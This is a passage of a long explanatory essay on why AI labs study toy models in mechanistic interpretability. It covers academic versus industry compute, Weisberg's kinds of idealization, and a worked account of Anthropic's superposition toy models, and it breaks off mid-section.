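# Toy-model research at frontier AI labs and what it shows about why researchers choose small models

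## What toy models are and how unequal compute is

In machine-learning research, a toy model is a deliberately simplified neural network or task that a researcher builds to show one phenomenon clearly, not for practical use. Many toy models are small enough to train on a laptop, yet Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train some of the largest AI models in the world, also publish research on them. Small networks may answer certain questions better than large ones do. Researchers may also fall back on them when large ones cost too much, in which case the choice would reflect budgets more than science. Judging between these explanations requires some vocabulary and a sense of how much computing power different researchers have.

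### Parameters, transformers and FLOP

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, mostly the entries of matrices, and its layers are the successive stages of the chain. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them over many steps to bring the output closer to the desired one. For a language model, the desired output is the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

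Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, a running sum that starts as this vector and passes through every layer. A layer usually has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which each take the stream as input and add their output back to it. Attention moves information between positions. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and brings over a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix is used to convert the stream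 into a probability for every token that could come next.

Researchers measure the cost of all this in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of training compute, the FLOP that go into training a model, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. The rule ignores some of the computation in attention, but it is still a good approximation. Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with a billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.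 *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at 1.9 × 10²¹.

By the same rule, training an imaginary toy transformer with 200,000 parameters on a billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Most AI research runs on chips called GPUs. The Nvidia A100, a GPU built for data centres, can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it would finish the job in about four seconds at full speed, and in under seven minutes at a hundredth of that speed.

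Studying a network after training also takes computation, which counts as analysis compute. When a developer releases a model's parameters, a researcher who downloads them needs compute only for the analysis, because the developer has already done the training.

### Four kinds of small model

"Small model" has at least four meanings, and switching between them leads to errors in arguments about why researchers use small models.

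Toy models are usually the smallest by a wide margin. In one well-known case, a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood that method only in retrospect, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The task was useful to researchers because it was simple enough for someone to work out the whole method.

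A small-scale proxy is a small version of a large model that a lab trains to predict how the large one will behave. For example, a lab might compare two training recipes for a model with a hundred billion parameters by trying both on a model with one billion. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that labs run such trials to be sure of an algorithm before committing a large amount of compute to it. The proxy is therefore a compute-driven choice, meaning a choice of model size that the researcher would change if compute were free. The lab could then run both recipes at full size.

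Small pretrained language models are ordinary language models with few parameters. The usual example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 with about 124 million parameters. Another is Pythia-160M, a smaller model from the same family as Pythia-1B. These models were trained on ordinary text that nobody designed to isolate a phenomenon. Their internal computations are therefore far messier than those of the modular-addition network, though both are tiny by commercial standards.

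Companies also deploy small production models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), which cost less to run than their flagships. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI development, thinks o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on its size. That upper limit is about 34,000 times the training compute of Pythia-160M. A model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still require more compute than any university group has.

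### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Most of the labs' published toy-model work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process, but the parameters it produces come with no explanation. In a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and independent research groups, Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for understanding a network. A person meets it if they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

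One main approach is reverse engineering, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into three steps. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests it. The first step is difficult because individual neurons, the obvious parts to choose, often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations rather than as the value of any one neuron. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out one behaviour.

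The last step, checking a claim about what a network computes, is harder for a large language model because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### What academics have and what labs have

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named the inequality in computing power the "compute divide". They analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012.

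Four years later, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined some 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among models in the top quarter for training compute relative to their contemporaries, the share produced by academic labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, industrial labs alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one. Besiroglu and colleagues also report that groups with industry authors at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, used hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. That multiple is best treated as rough because they give the sample size as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another.

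The most direct evidence of how much compute an individual academic can use is a survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran over three weeks in April 2024. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better supplied could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17% reported pretraining language models of even modest size (under a billion parameters), whereas 57% used their GPUs to analyse models. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its percentages may not represent academics at large. Even so, Allen and Taufer (2026) relied on a 2024 survey with the same headline figures when they described academic computing in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026.

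More recent studies have larger samples but count the hardware reported in published papers instead. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that serve as the basis for many applications). The median was again four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. The study found no strong relation between the amount of hardware and whether the senior author worked in a university or a company, although industry dominated the very top of the range. These counts are probably too low. Only about one in six papers gave a number of GPUs, and when Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers against their authors' own reports, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated.

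Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extend the data to 2025 for natural language processing, using 13,921 papers from three leading conferences. Median reported computing capacity per paper rose almost fourteenfold in five years, mainly because chips got faster and setups of three to eight GPUs became more common. Large clusters stayed rare, with nine or more GPUs used in 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a count. Unlike Hao and colleagues, Chen and Bao's team found higher capacity in papers with industry authors. Both findings would make sense if the typical published experiment is modest wherever its authors work and the divide appears among the few very large experiments.

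Those few are very large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though it rates that estimate as low-precision. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this run cost about $490 million, but warns that much of the estimate depends on vague public statements by xAI. By comparison, Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024.

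The table compares these runs with three Pythia models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated the Pythia times by measuring single training steps on four A100s and extrapolating. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 times come from simple division, which assumes that the chips run constantly at their theoretical peak and ignores that such models would not fit in the chips' memory.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
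|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Pythia-1B | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 18 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3 × 10²² | 170 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 540 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 13,000 years |

The companies with the most compute can now train a model at GPT-4's scale without much difficulty. Lee (2025) estimated in December 2025 that one data centre could complete more than 20 such training runs in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's training compute figures understate the total compute a lab uses, because they include only the final training run and not the experiments before it.

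Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of each company's total compute in December 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The H100 is a faster successor to the A100, and four A100s are equivalent to fewer than two H100s. The totals include the chips that serve customers, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and they do not show how much any one researcher can use.

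Publicly funded computing has narrowed the gap between academia and industry only a little. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to shared computers, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. According to them, industry still produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

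### Why the gap invites suspicion

Given how unequal compute is, an obvious but unflattering explanation for a paper about a one-layer transformer is that the researchers could not get access to a large model. There is some evidence that academics do adapt in this way. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the 25 largest subfields of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. Where compute-related words in abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. They concluded that academics were moving toward research that needs less compute and toward pretrained models released by industry. Word counts are a crude measure of compute, but survey results are consistent with this finding. Two-thirds of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower, and the survey's authors inferred that most would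 run experiments needing more compute if they had the hardware.

A shortage of compute is a better explanation for the use of small pretrained models than for the use of toy models. Four A100s supply at most 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The hypothetical 200,000-parameter transformer needs about 1/600,000 of that, so its training compute is roughly as far below a typical academic budget as Grok 4's is above it. A shortage of GPUs explains why a doctoral student does not train a rival to GPT-4, but it is a poor explanation of why the same student would study modular addition instead of Pythia-160M, which four GPUs could train in three days and anyone can download for free. Resources still matter to some extent, because a project may involve hundreds of training runs, and a larger network takes more compute to analyze and more of the student's time.

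These motives are hard to separate at a university, where compute is scarce whether or not that is why researchers chose a small model. Researchers at a company with a million GPUs are much less constrained, at least if some of that compute reaches them, so their use of toy models is better evidence of why researchers choose them.

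## The argument from the labs' choice, premise by premise

Written out in full, the inference from what the labs do to what small models are worth has six steps:

1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could afford far larger models for the studies in which their researchers use toy models.
2. If only budget kept models small, researchers with the budget would use larger ones.
3. Researchers at these labs still choose toy models for some questions.
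4. So budget alone does not explain their choice.
5. Researchers elsewhere face the same scientific considerations.
6. So their small models may be scientifically justified too.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions. The other four are premises.

### Which steps follow and which need evidence

Step 4 follows from the first three. If budget were the only thing keeping the labs' models small, their researchers would use larger ones. For some questions they do not, so something besides budget must keep those models small.

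The conclusion, however, covers only the questions for which lab researchers pick toy models, and it leaves many explanations open. A researcher might use a small network because she learned on small networks as a student, because it will yield a paper before a deadline, or because her employer would not let her publish details of a production model. These reasons are neither budgetary nor scientific. To get from step 4 to step 6, the argument must therefore add the premise that scientific reasons explain at least part of what budget does not.

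With that premise added, the rest of the argument follows. If some property of a question makes a toy model the better tool at Anthropic, it does so at a university too, unless the university's circumstances differ in a way that matters. The "may" in step 6 is still important, because a doctoral student who studies a different question on an equally small network gets no support from the labs' example.

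Premise 1 is about compute, and toy models should be compared with the next realistic option, which is usually far smaller than GPT-4. A thousandth of Anthropic's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates it, could train Pythia-1B within 45 minutes at full speed, or in about two hours at a third of full speed. One training run therefore uses little of the company's compute, but good evidence for premise 1 would show whether individual researchers can get enough compute for a whole study.

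Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if "only" is taken strictly, since removing the sole obstacle to larger models should lead researchers to use them. It can still fail in practice, because a lab that can afford a larger model may prefer to use the compute elsewhere. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the larger model cost almost nothing extra, for example because the lab had already trained it.

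For premise 3, published papers are enough to show that lab researchers use toy models. To show that researchers *choose* them, we also need to know that the model is a real toy model and not a small-scale proxy, and that the researchers had access to a larger one. The best sign is a team that uses large models for some questions and toy models for others during the same period.

Premise 5 requires comparing the research questions and circumstances of labs and outsiders. Lab researchers may be able to check a toy result on a production model whose parameters they hold, while outsiders can check it only on models that developers have released. If a toy model is worth building mainly as a first step toward such a check, the lab's reason for building one applies only partly to outsiders.

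### Forced, chosen, or both at once

A tight budget can force researchers to use a small model that they would also have chosen freely. A poorly funded group may have a good scientific reason to use a small network and also have no alternative, just as someone who cannot afford a car may also prefer to cycle to work.

To sort these cases, we need to know both whether the researcher could have used a larger model and whether they would have switched to one if compute had been free.

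| | Would switch if compute were free | Would stay with the small model |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger model out of reach** | Forced | Both at once |
| **Larger model within reach** | Economy | Chosen |

"Economy" covers the small-scale proxies that labs use even when they could afford the larger test. Because of these cases, a lab's large budget does not by itself prove that it chose a small model for scientific reasons.

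University studies often belong in the top row, where an outside observer can't tell the two cells apart. At a lab, an observer has to work out whether researchers used a small model to save compute or because they preferred it for other reasons. This is easier when a larger model would have needed so little compute that saving it could hardly have been the reason.

### When a choice is compute-driven

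By definition, whether a choice is compute-driven depends on what the researcher would have done if compute for both training and analysis had been free. The question under study, the researcher's skills and the time available must stay the same in this comparison.

A student might want to know how well language models with 70 billion parameters summarise court judgments. If her university's GPUs can only run a model with one billion, she might study that instead and note the limitation. Her choice would clearly be compute-driven, because she wanted to study the larger models all along and would switch to them at once if she had free compute.

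Suppose a researcher at a lab wants to know how a transformer combines two stored facts, such as who someone's mother is and where that mother was born. She makes up a few hundred people and trains a two-layer transformer on sentences about them. The network has eight attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. To find out which heads work together, she switches off every possible combination, which takes 2⁸ = 256 tests. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the same experiment would take 2¹⁴⁴ tests, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Would she still choose the small model if compute were free?

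Whether she would still choose a small network depends on what "free" compute means. The more useful reading is that she pays nothing for compute while the hardware, methods and deadlines of the day stay the same. She would then keep the small network, because her difficulty is making sense of a large one. With unlimited compute she could run all 2 × 10⁴³ tests, which would seem to remove her reason for using a small network. But no existing machine could run that many, and a table of the results wouldn't help her understand how the network works.

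Suppose also that with free compute she would repeat her experiment on a large model for comparison. Her use of the toy model is still not compute-driven, but her decision to leave out the large model is. A single paper can therefore contain both kinds of decision, so the definition has to apply to each choice of model separately.

### Why neither words nor behaviour settles the matter

The reasons researchers give for using small models can be a misleading guide to what they would do with free compute. Researchers usually write up their reasons after the experiment, for reviewers they hope to persuade. A team that could not get more GPUs has an incentive to present its small network as a choice made on principle. Conversely, a team that lacked time or interest may cite "limited compute" in the limitations section because it is a respectable excuse. At a company, confidentiality may keep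 employees from giving the real reason. Even honest answers can mislead, since people are often poor judges of what they would do under conditions they have never experienced.

Researchers' choices are in one way better evidence than their statements, because experiments take time and resources, and a researcher who passes over an available large model gives something up. But the same choice could have several explanations, including habit or a small compute allocation within the lab. Labs also don't publish all their research. If a lab publishes its toy-model studies but keeps its work on production models private, outsiders will overestimate how much its researchers prefer toy models.

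The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together, especially when a team gives its reason before making the choice. If a team says in advance that it needs a network simple enough to check by hand, and still uses one after its compute has grown a hundredfold, habit and budget are less likely to explain the choice. How a team's choices change as its compute grows is therefore particularly informative, and philosophers of science draw a distinction that helps interpret such changes.

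### Two reasons to simplify

Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, drew the distinction in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Idealization means deliberately introducing distortions into a theory or model. Weisberg sorted idealizations by how the scientist justifies the distortion and what the scientist ultimately hopes to represent.

Galilean idealization simplifies a problem to make it tractable. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, recount one of Weisberg's examples. Galileo wanted to study how bodies fall without resistance but had no vacuum, so he used the least resistant setting he could find and assumed that the result would be about the same. The justification for such a simplification is pragmatic and lasts only as long as the practical obstacle does. As computing power and mathematical techniques improve, scientists should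 remove the distortions step by step, aiming for a complete and accurate representation.

Minimalist idealization keeps "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon", in Weisberg's words. For example, one derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't affect the prediction. Leaving them out helps to show what does affect it, so researchers would have no reason to add them back even with a faster computer.

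In multiple-models idealization, Weisberg's third kind, researchers build several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose. Weather forecasters, for example, combine models with conflicting assumptions to get better predictions. A lab that studies the same phenomenon in toy models and production models might be doing something similar, so its work on large models isn't necessarily a rejection of small ones.

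Philosophers use these labels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* applies "Galilean" to any deliberate distortion and notes that only some authors reserve it for distortions that scientists can later remove. The narrower sense is the useful one here.

Boyle's law is a description that leaves things out, but a toy neural network is a real object that a researcher can describe with complete accuracy. The researcher idealizes when treating the network as a stand-in for a larger one. Used this way, it resembles a fruit fly in a genetics laboratory, which the encyclopedia would call a surrogate model. We can still ask, as Weisberg does, whether the stand-in is simple because something better was impractical or because its simplicity makes the cause visible.

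### What each reason predicts as compute grows

The two justifications lead to different expectations about a lab whose compute grows every year. In the simplest case, a researcher uses whichever is smaller, the size that suits the question or the largest size that the budget allows:

size used = min(preferred size, affordable size).

Suppose the simplification is Galilean and compute is the obstacle. The researcher would prefer a network as large as the production models she wants to understand, so her networks should grow with her compute budget. If her budget per run grew fivefold a year, as training compute at the frontier has, it would be 125 times as large after three years. A transformer with 200,000 parameters could then grow to 25 million on the same amount of text. If she increased the text in proportion to the parameters, compute would rise with the square of the network's size,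 and the network would grow by a factor of √125, or about 11, to 2.2 million parameters.

If the simplification is minimalist, the preferred model size is small and depends on the research question. Once the lab has enough compute to train a model of that size, having more doesn't make a larger model preferable. The researcher might instead use the extra compute to repeat the experiment from a thousand random starting points or to vary the task.

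This comparison works only if the question stays the same. A lab may stop using toy models for a question because it has answered that question, and the average size of the networks in its papers may rise because its researchers have turned to new questions. Checking a toy result on a large model also doesn't show that the toy model was only a temporary substitute. To learn why researchers choose toy models, we need to see whether they return to them for new questions of the same type when large models are readily available.

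A third limit is the size of the largest network that anyone can analyse. Weisberg's account of Galilean idealization covers mathematical techniques as well as computing power, and techniques for understanding networks need not improve as fast as labs buy chips. A researcher may study small networks for years because no method works on large ones, and intend to switch as soon as one does. Her choice is Galilean even though a lack of compute doesn't explain it. So if a lab keeps using toy models as its compute grows, that counts against budget as the explanation, but it does not establish that the simplicity is valuable in itself. To find that out, one would have to see what the lab does when better methods arrive.

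Removing a simplification is also harder than it sounds. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue from examples in economics that scientists can rarely reverse an idealization. The omitted factors may depend on one another, so that adding one alters what is already in the model, and the mathematics doesn't work without some of the assumptions. Toy networks raise a similar difficulty. A modular-addition network with a billion parameters would still only do modular addition, because much of the simplification lies in the task. To make the task realistic, the researcher would have to replace it with ordinary text, and would then no longer know in advance what the network should compute. A Galilean researcher who intends to scale up might therefore fail even with ample compute.

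The Galilean prediction survives in a more modest form. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) respond to such criticisms by pointing out that scientists can remove idealizations gradually and incompletely. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom with an electron that obeyed Newtonian mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity and correctly predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum, although his model still treated the proton as having no internal structure. By analogy, a lab with Galilean motives should produce a series of steadily less simplified networks, rather than go straight from networks that do modular addition to Claude.

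### An objection from evolutionary biology

Rohwer and Rice object that some idealizations fit neither description. Their main example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Many biologists thought natural selection must favour restraint for the good of the group. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether selection among individuals alone could produce that restraint.

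In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth V, and an injury costs C, which is greater than V. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt. Doves make a display and retreat if the opponent attacks. Two Hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average, a Hawk takes the whole of V from a Dove, and two Doves get V/2 each. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, the two strategies do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

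which gives p = V/C. With a resource worth 2 and an injury that costs 10, the population settles at one Hawk in five. Most contests then involve at least one animal that will not escalate, and nothing in the calculation appeals to the good of the group.

The game assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction, random pairing and several other things that are false of real animals. These assumptions all make the mathematics easier, which suggests Galilean idealization. But Rohwer and Rice argue that biologists should keep them no matter how powerful computers become, because they let one model cover many species that differ in those details. They also deny that the game is minimalist, since it isn't meant to isolate what caused restraint in any actual population. They propose a fourth category, hypothetical pattern idealization, for models used to explore how something could happen.

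The best reply is that Weisberg's categories sort justifications, and one assumption can have several. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, describe the types as each having "its own justification". An infinite population can be both convenient for calculation and useful for generality. To test whether convenience is the only reason for the assumption, we can ask whether any reason to keep it would remain if calculation were effortless. In the Hawk-Dove game, one would, as Rohwer and Rice themselves insist. The distinction between simplifications that depend on limited computing power and those that do not therefore still holds, and the argument from the labs' choice requires only that distinction.

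Even on this reply, a simplification can be worth keeping without isolating the cause of anything in the real world. A toy network that develops a mechanism in a made-up task proves that the mechanism is possible. The researcher's reasons for choosing a small network can't show whether the same mechanism operates in a production model, even when the lab has plenty of compute.

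## Anthropic's toy models of superposition and the value of a known answer

One possible explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of input is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes absent features appear slightly active too. Researchers had suggested this explanation before 2022, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard knew of no clear demonstration. They provided one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks with as few as two weights.

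### A network that has to compress its input

The experiment starts with invented data. Each example is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each standing for one feature, such as a mention of a particular famous person. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ. These choices imitate real data, in which Elhage and colleagues expected most features to be rare, features to outnumber neurons, and some features to matter more to the task than others.

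The network has to compress the n numbers into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Column Wᵢ is the direction in the hidden space that stands for feature i. The biases, b, are n further adjustable numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training reduces the loss

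L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

which is the squared error over all examples, with more weight on important features.

The diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW are close to 1 for features that the network represents and close to 0 for those it drops. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two features' directions overlap, and therefore how much one feature leaks into the reconstruction of the other. Without superposition, at most m diagonal entries are near 1 and all other entries are near 0.

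If we remove the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of such a linear network behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, but the right-hand sum grows when their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network does best by storing the m most important features and ignoring the rest. A ReLU changes this because it sets negative outputs to zero. When only one feature is active, which is common if features are rare, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss.

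### When two features should share a dimension

A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network has one hidden dimension for two equally important features. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The network could dedicate its dimension to one feature and always guess the mean of the other, which is p/2. It then reconstructs the stored feature perfectly, and its expected squared error on the other is that feature's variance:

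cost of dedicating = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it could store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no biases. The hidden value is then x₁ − x₂, and the reconstructions are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both reconstructions are exact. If both are active, the larger value comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value. The mean square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, so the two errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², which gives

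cost of sharing = p²/3.

Sharing gives a lower loss than dedicating whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.0033 for sharing and 0.0308 for dedicating, roughly nine times as much. At p = 0.9, dedicating has the lower loss, 0.0975 compared with 0.27 for sharing.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a similar example in which features are either on or off and the network guesses zero for the one it drops. The crossover in their example is at 1/2, so the exact threshold depends on such details. They also show that the best linear readout of the shared dimension leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The same holds in the example above, where the two unexplained halves add up to exactly the error from dedicating the dimension to one feature, so the entire advantage of sharing comes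 from the ReLU.

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. Besides the two solutions compared here, he found another for features that are common and important. Both weights are about 1/√2, so the two features point the same way and the network can't distinguish them. He could calculate the loss exactly only because the network was so small.

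### Phase changes and polygons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on the setting, the networks left out the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension. Gradual changes in the settings produced abrupt changes between these outcomes, which the paper calls phase changes. In the example above, the solution with the lower loss switches directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1] at p = 4/7.

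With more features, the networks produced regular shapes. One experiment had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

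To study these shapes in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature that shares its dimension with nothing else scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Values in between could have been spread out evenly, but they clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape.

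| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle shows why such arrangements work. Its three directions are 120° apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If one feature is active with value t, the other two each receive −t/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one.

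Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. They were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks.

### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features in overlapping directions would be of limited use if a network had to separate them before computing with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to compute the absolute value of each feature, with values now ranging from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature. The network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way, but the task had 100.

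When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more of the neurons represented several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. The network had reproduced the mixed neurons that make language models hard to interpret, and it was simple enough for the researchers to see why they formed.

They could also trace some of the method through the weights. In one recurring pattern, a neuron receives 2x₁ − x₂/2 and sends half of its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If x₁ is positive and x₂ is zero, the first output correctly receives x₁, but the second wrongly receives 4x₁. If x₂ is negative and x₁ is zero, the second output correctly receives |x₂|, and the first wrongly receives only |x₂|/4. Most of the interference is therefore from x₁ to the second output, and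 another neuron suppresses that output when x₁ would disturb it.

### Why the answer had to be known

Elhage and colleagues write that superposition is hard to study in ordinary networks because "we have no ground truth for what the features are". They use toy models because there "we do know what the features are!"

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a production model that seems to represent Hebrew text. She can check that it is active on Hebrew and inactive on English, and she can amplify it to see whether the output changes. But she can't determine from these tests whether the model's actual feature is Hebrew, right-to-left scripts in general or something nobody has a word for. She also can't determine how many features she has missed. In the toy model, she can compare her findings with the columns of W.

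More compute would let a researcher find more candidate directions and test each one more thoroughly, but she would still have no independent list to compare them with. Unlimited compute might provide one under the working definition in the 2022 paper. "Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, so someone could train larger and larger networks until every feature had its own neuron. With today's hardware and methods, however, even free compute would not supply the list, because nobody knows how large the network must be, a person would still have to interpret the neurons, and the larger network might use different features from the one under study.

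Saving compute is not a plausible motive for these experiments either. The network with 400 features and 30 dimensions has 12,400 parameters. Training it on a billion examples would take roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, counting each weight twice because the network uses it both to compress and to reconstruct. An A100 at full speed would need half a second. When Elhage and colleagues did use extra compute, it was to repeat training runs. In one experiment with ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. We would expect researchers with a minimalist reason for simplifying to use compute this way.

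Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research reproduced many of the results before publication. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported that this took "very little fuss".

A known answer requires artificial data, but the network doesn't have to be small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a much larger test bed with realistic correlations between features. One version contains 16,384 invented features. Networks for artificial data are usually small because an invented task needs few parameters. A small network also helps when a person has to read the weights, as with the absolute-value network.

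Other researchers can test their methods on a toy model with a known answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a technique for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on the 2022 toy model. The correct result is one mechanism for each column of W, so researchers would be able to see any error the technique made.

### Back to the same toy in 2025

Three years later, Anthropic was training tools that extract tens of millions of features from language models. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, nevertheless returned to the toy model with two colleagues to study a new problem. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines which connections between features are useful to the model's computation.

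The connections in question are virtual weights, which come from multiplying the matrices that lie between two features. In the toy model they are the entries of WᵀW. For the two features in opposite directions, these are

WᵀW = [1, −1; −1, 1],

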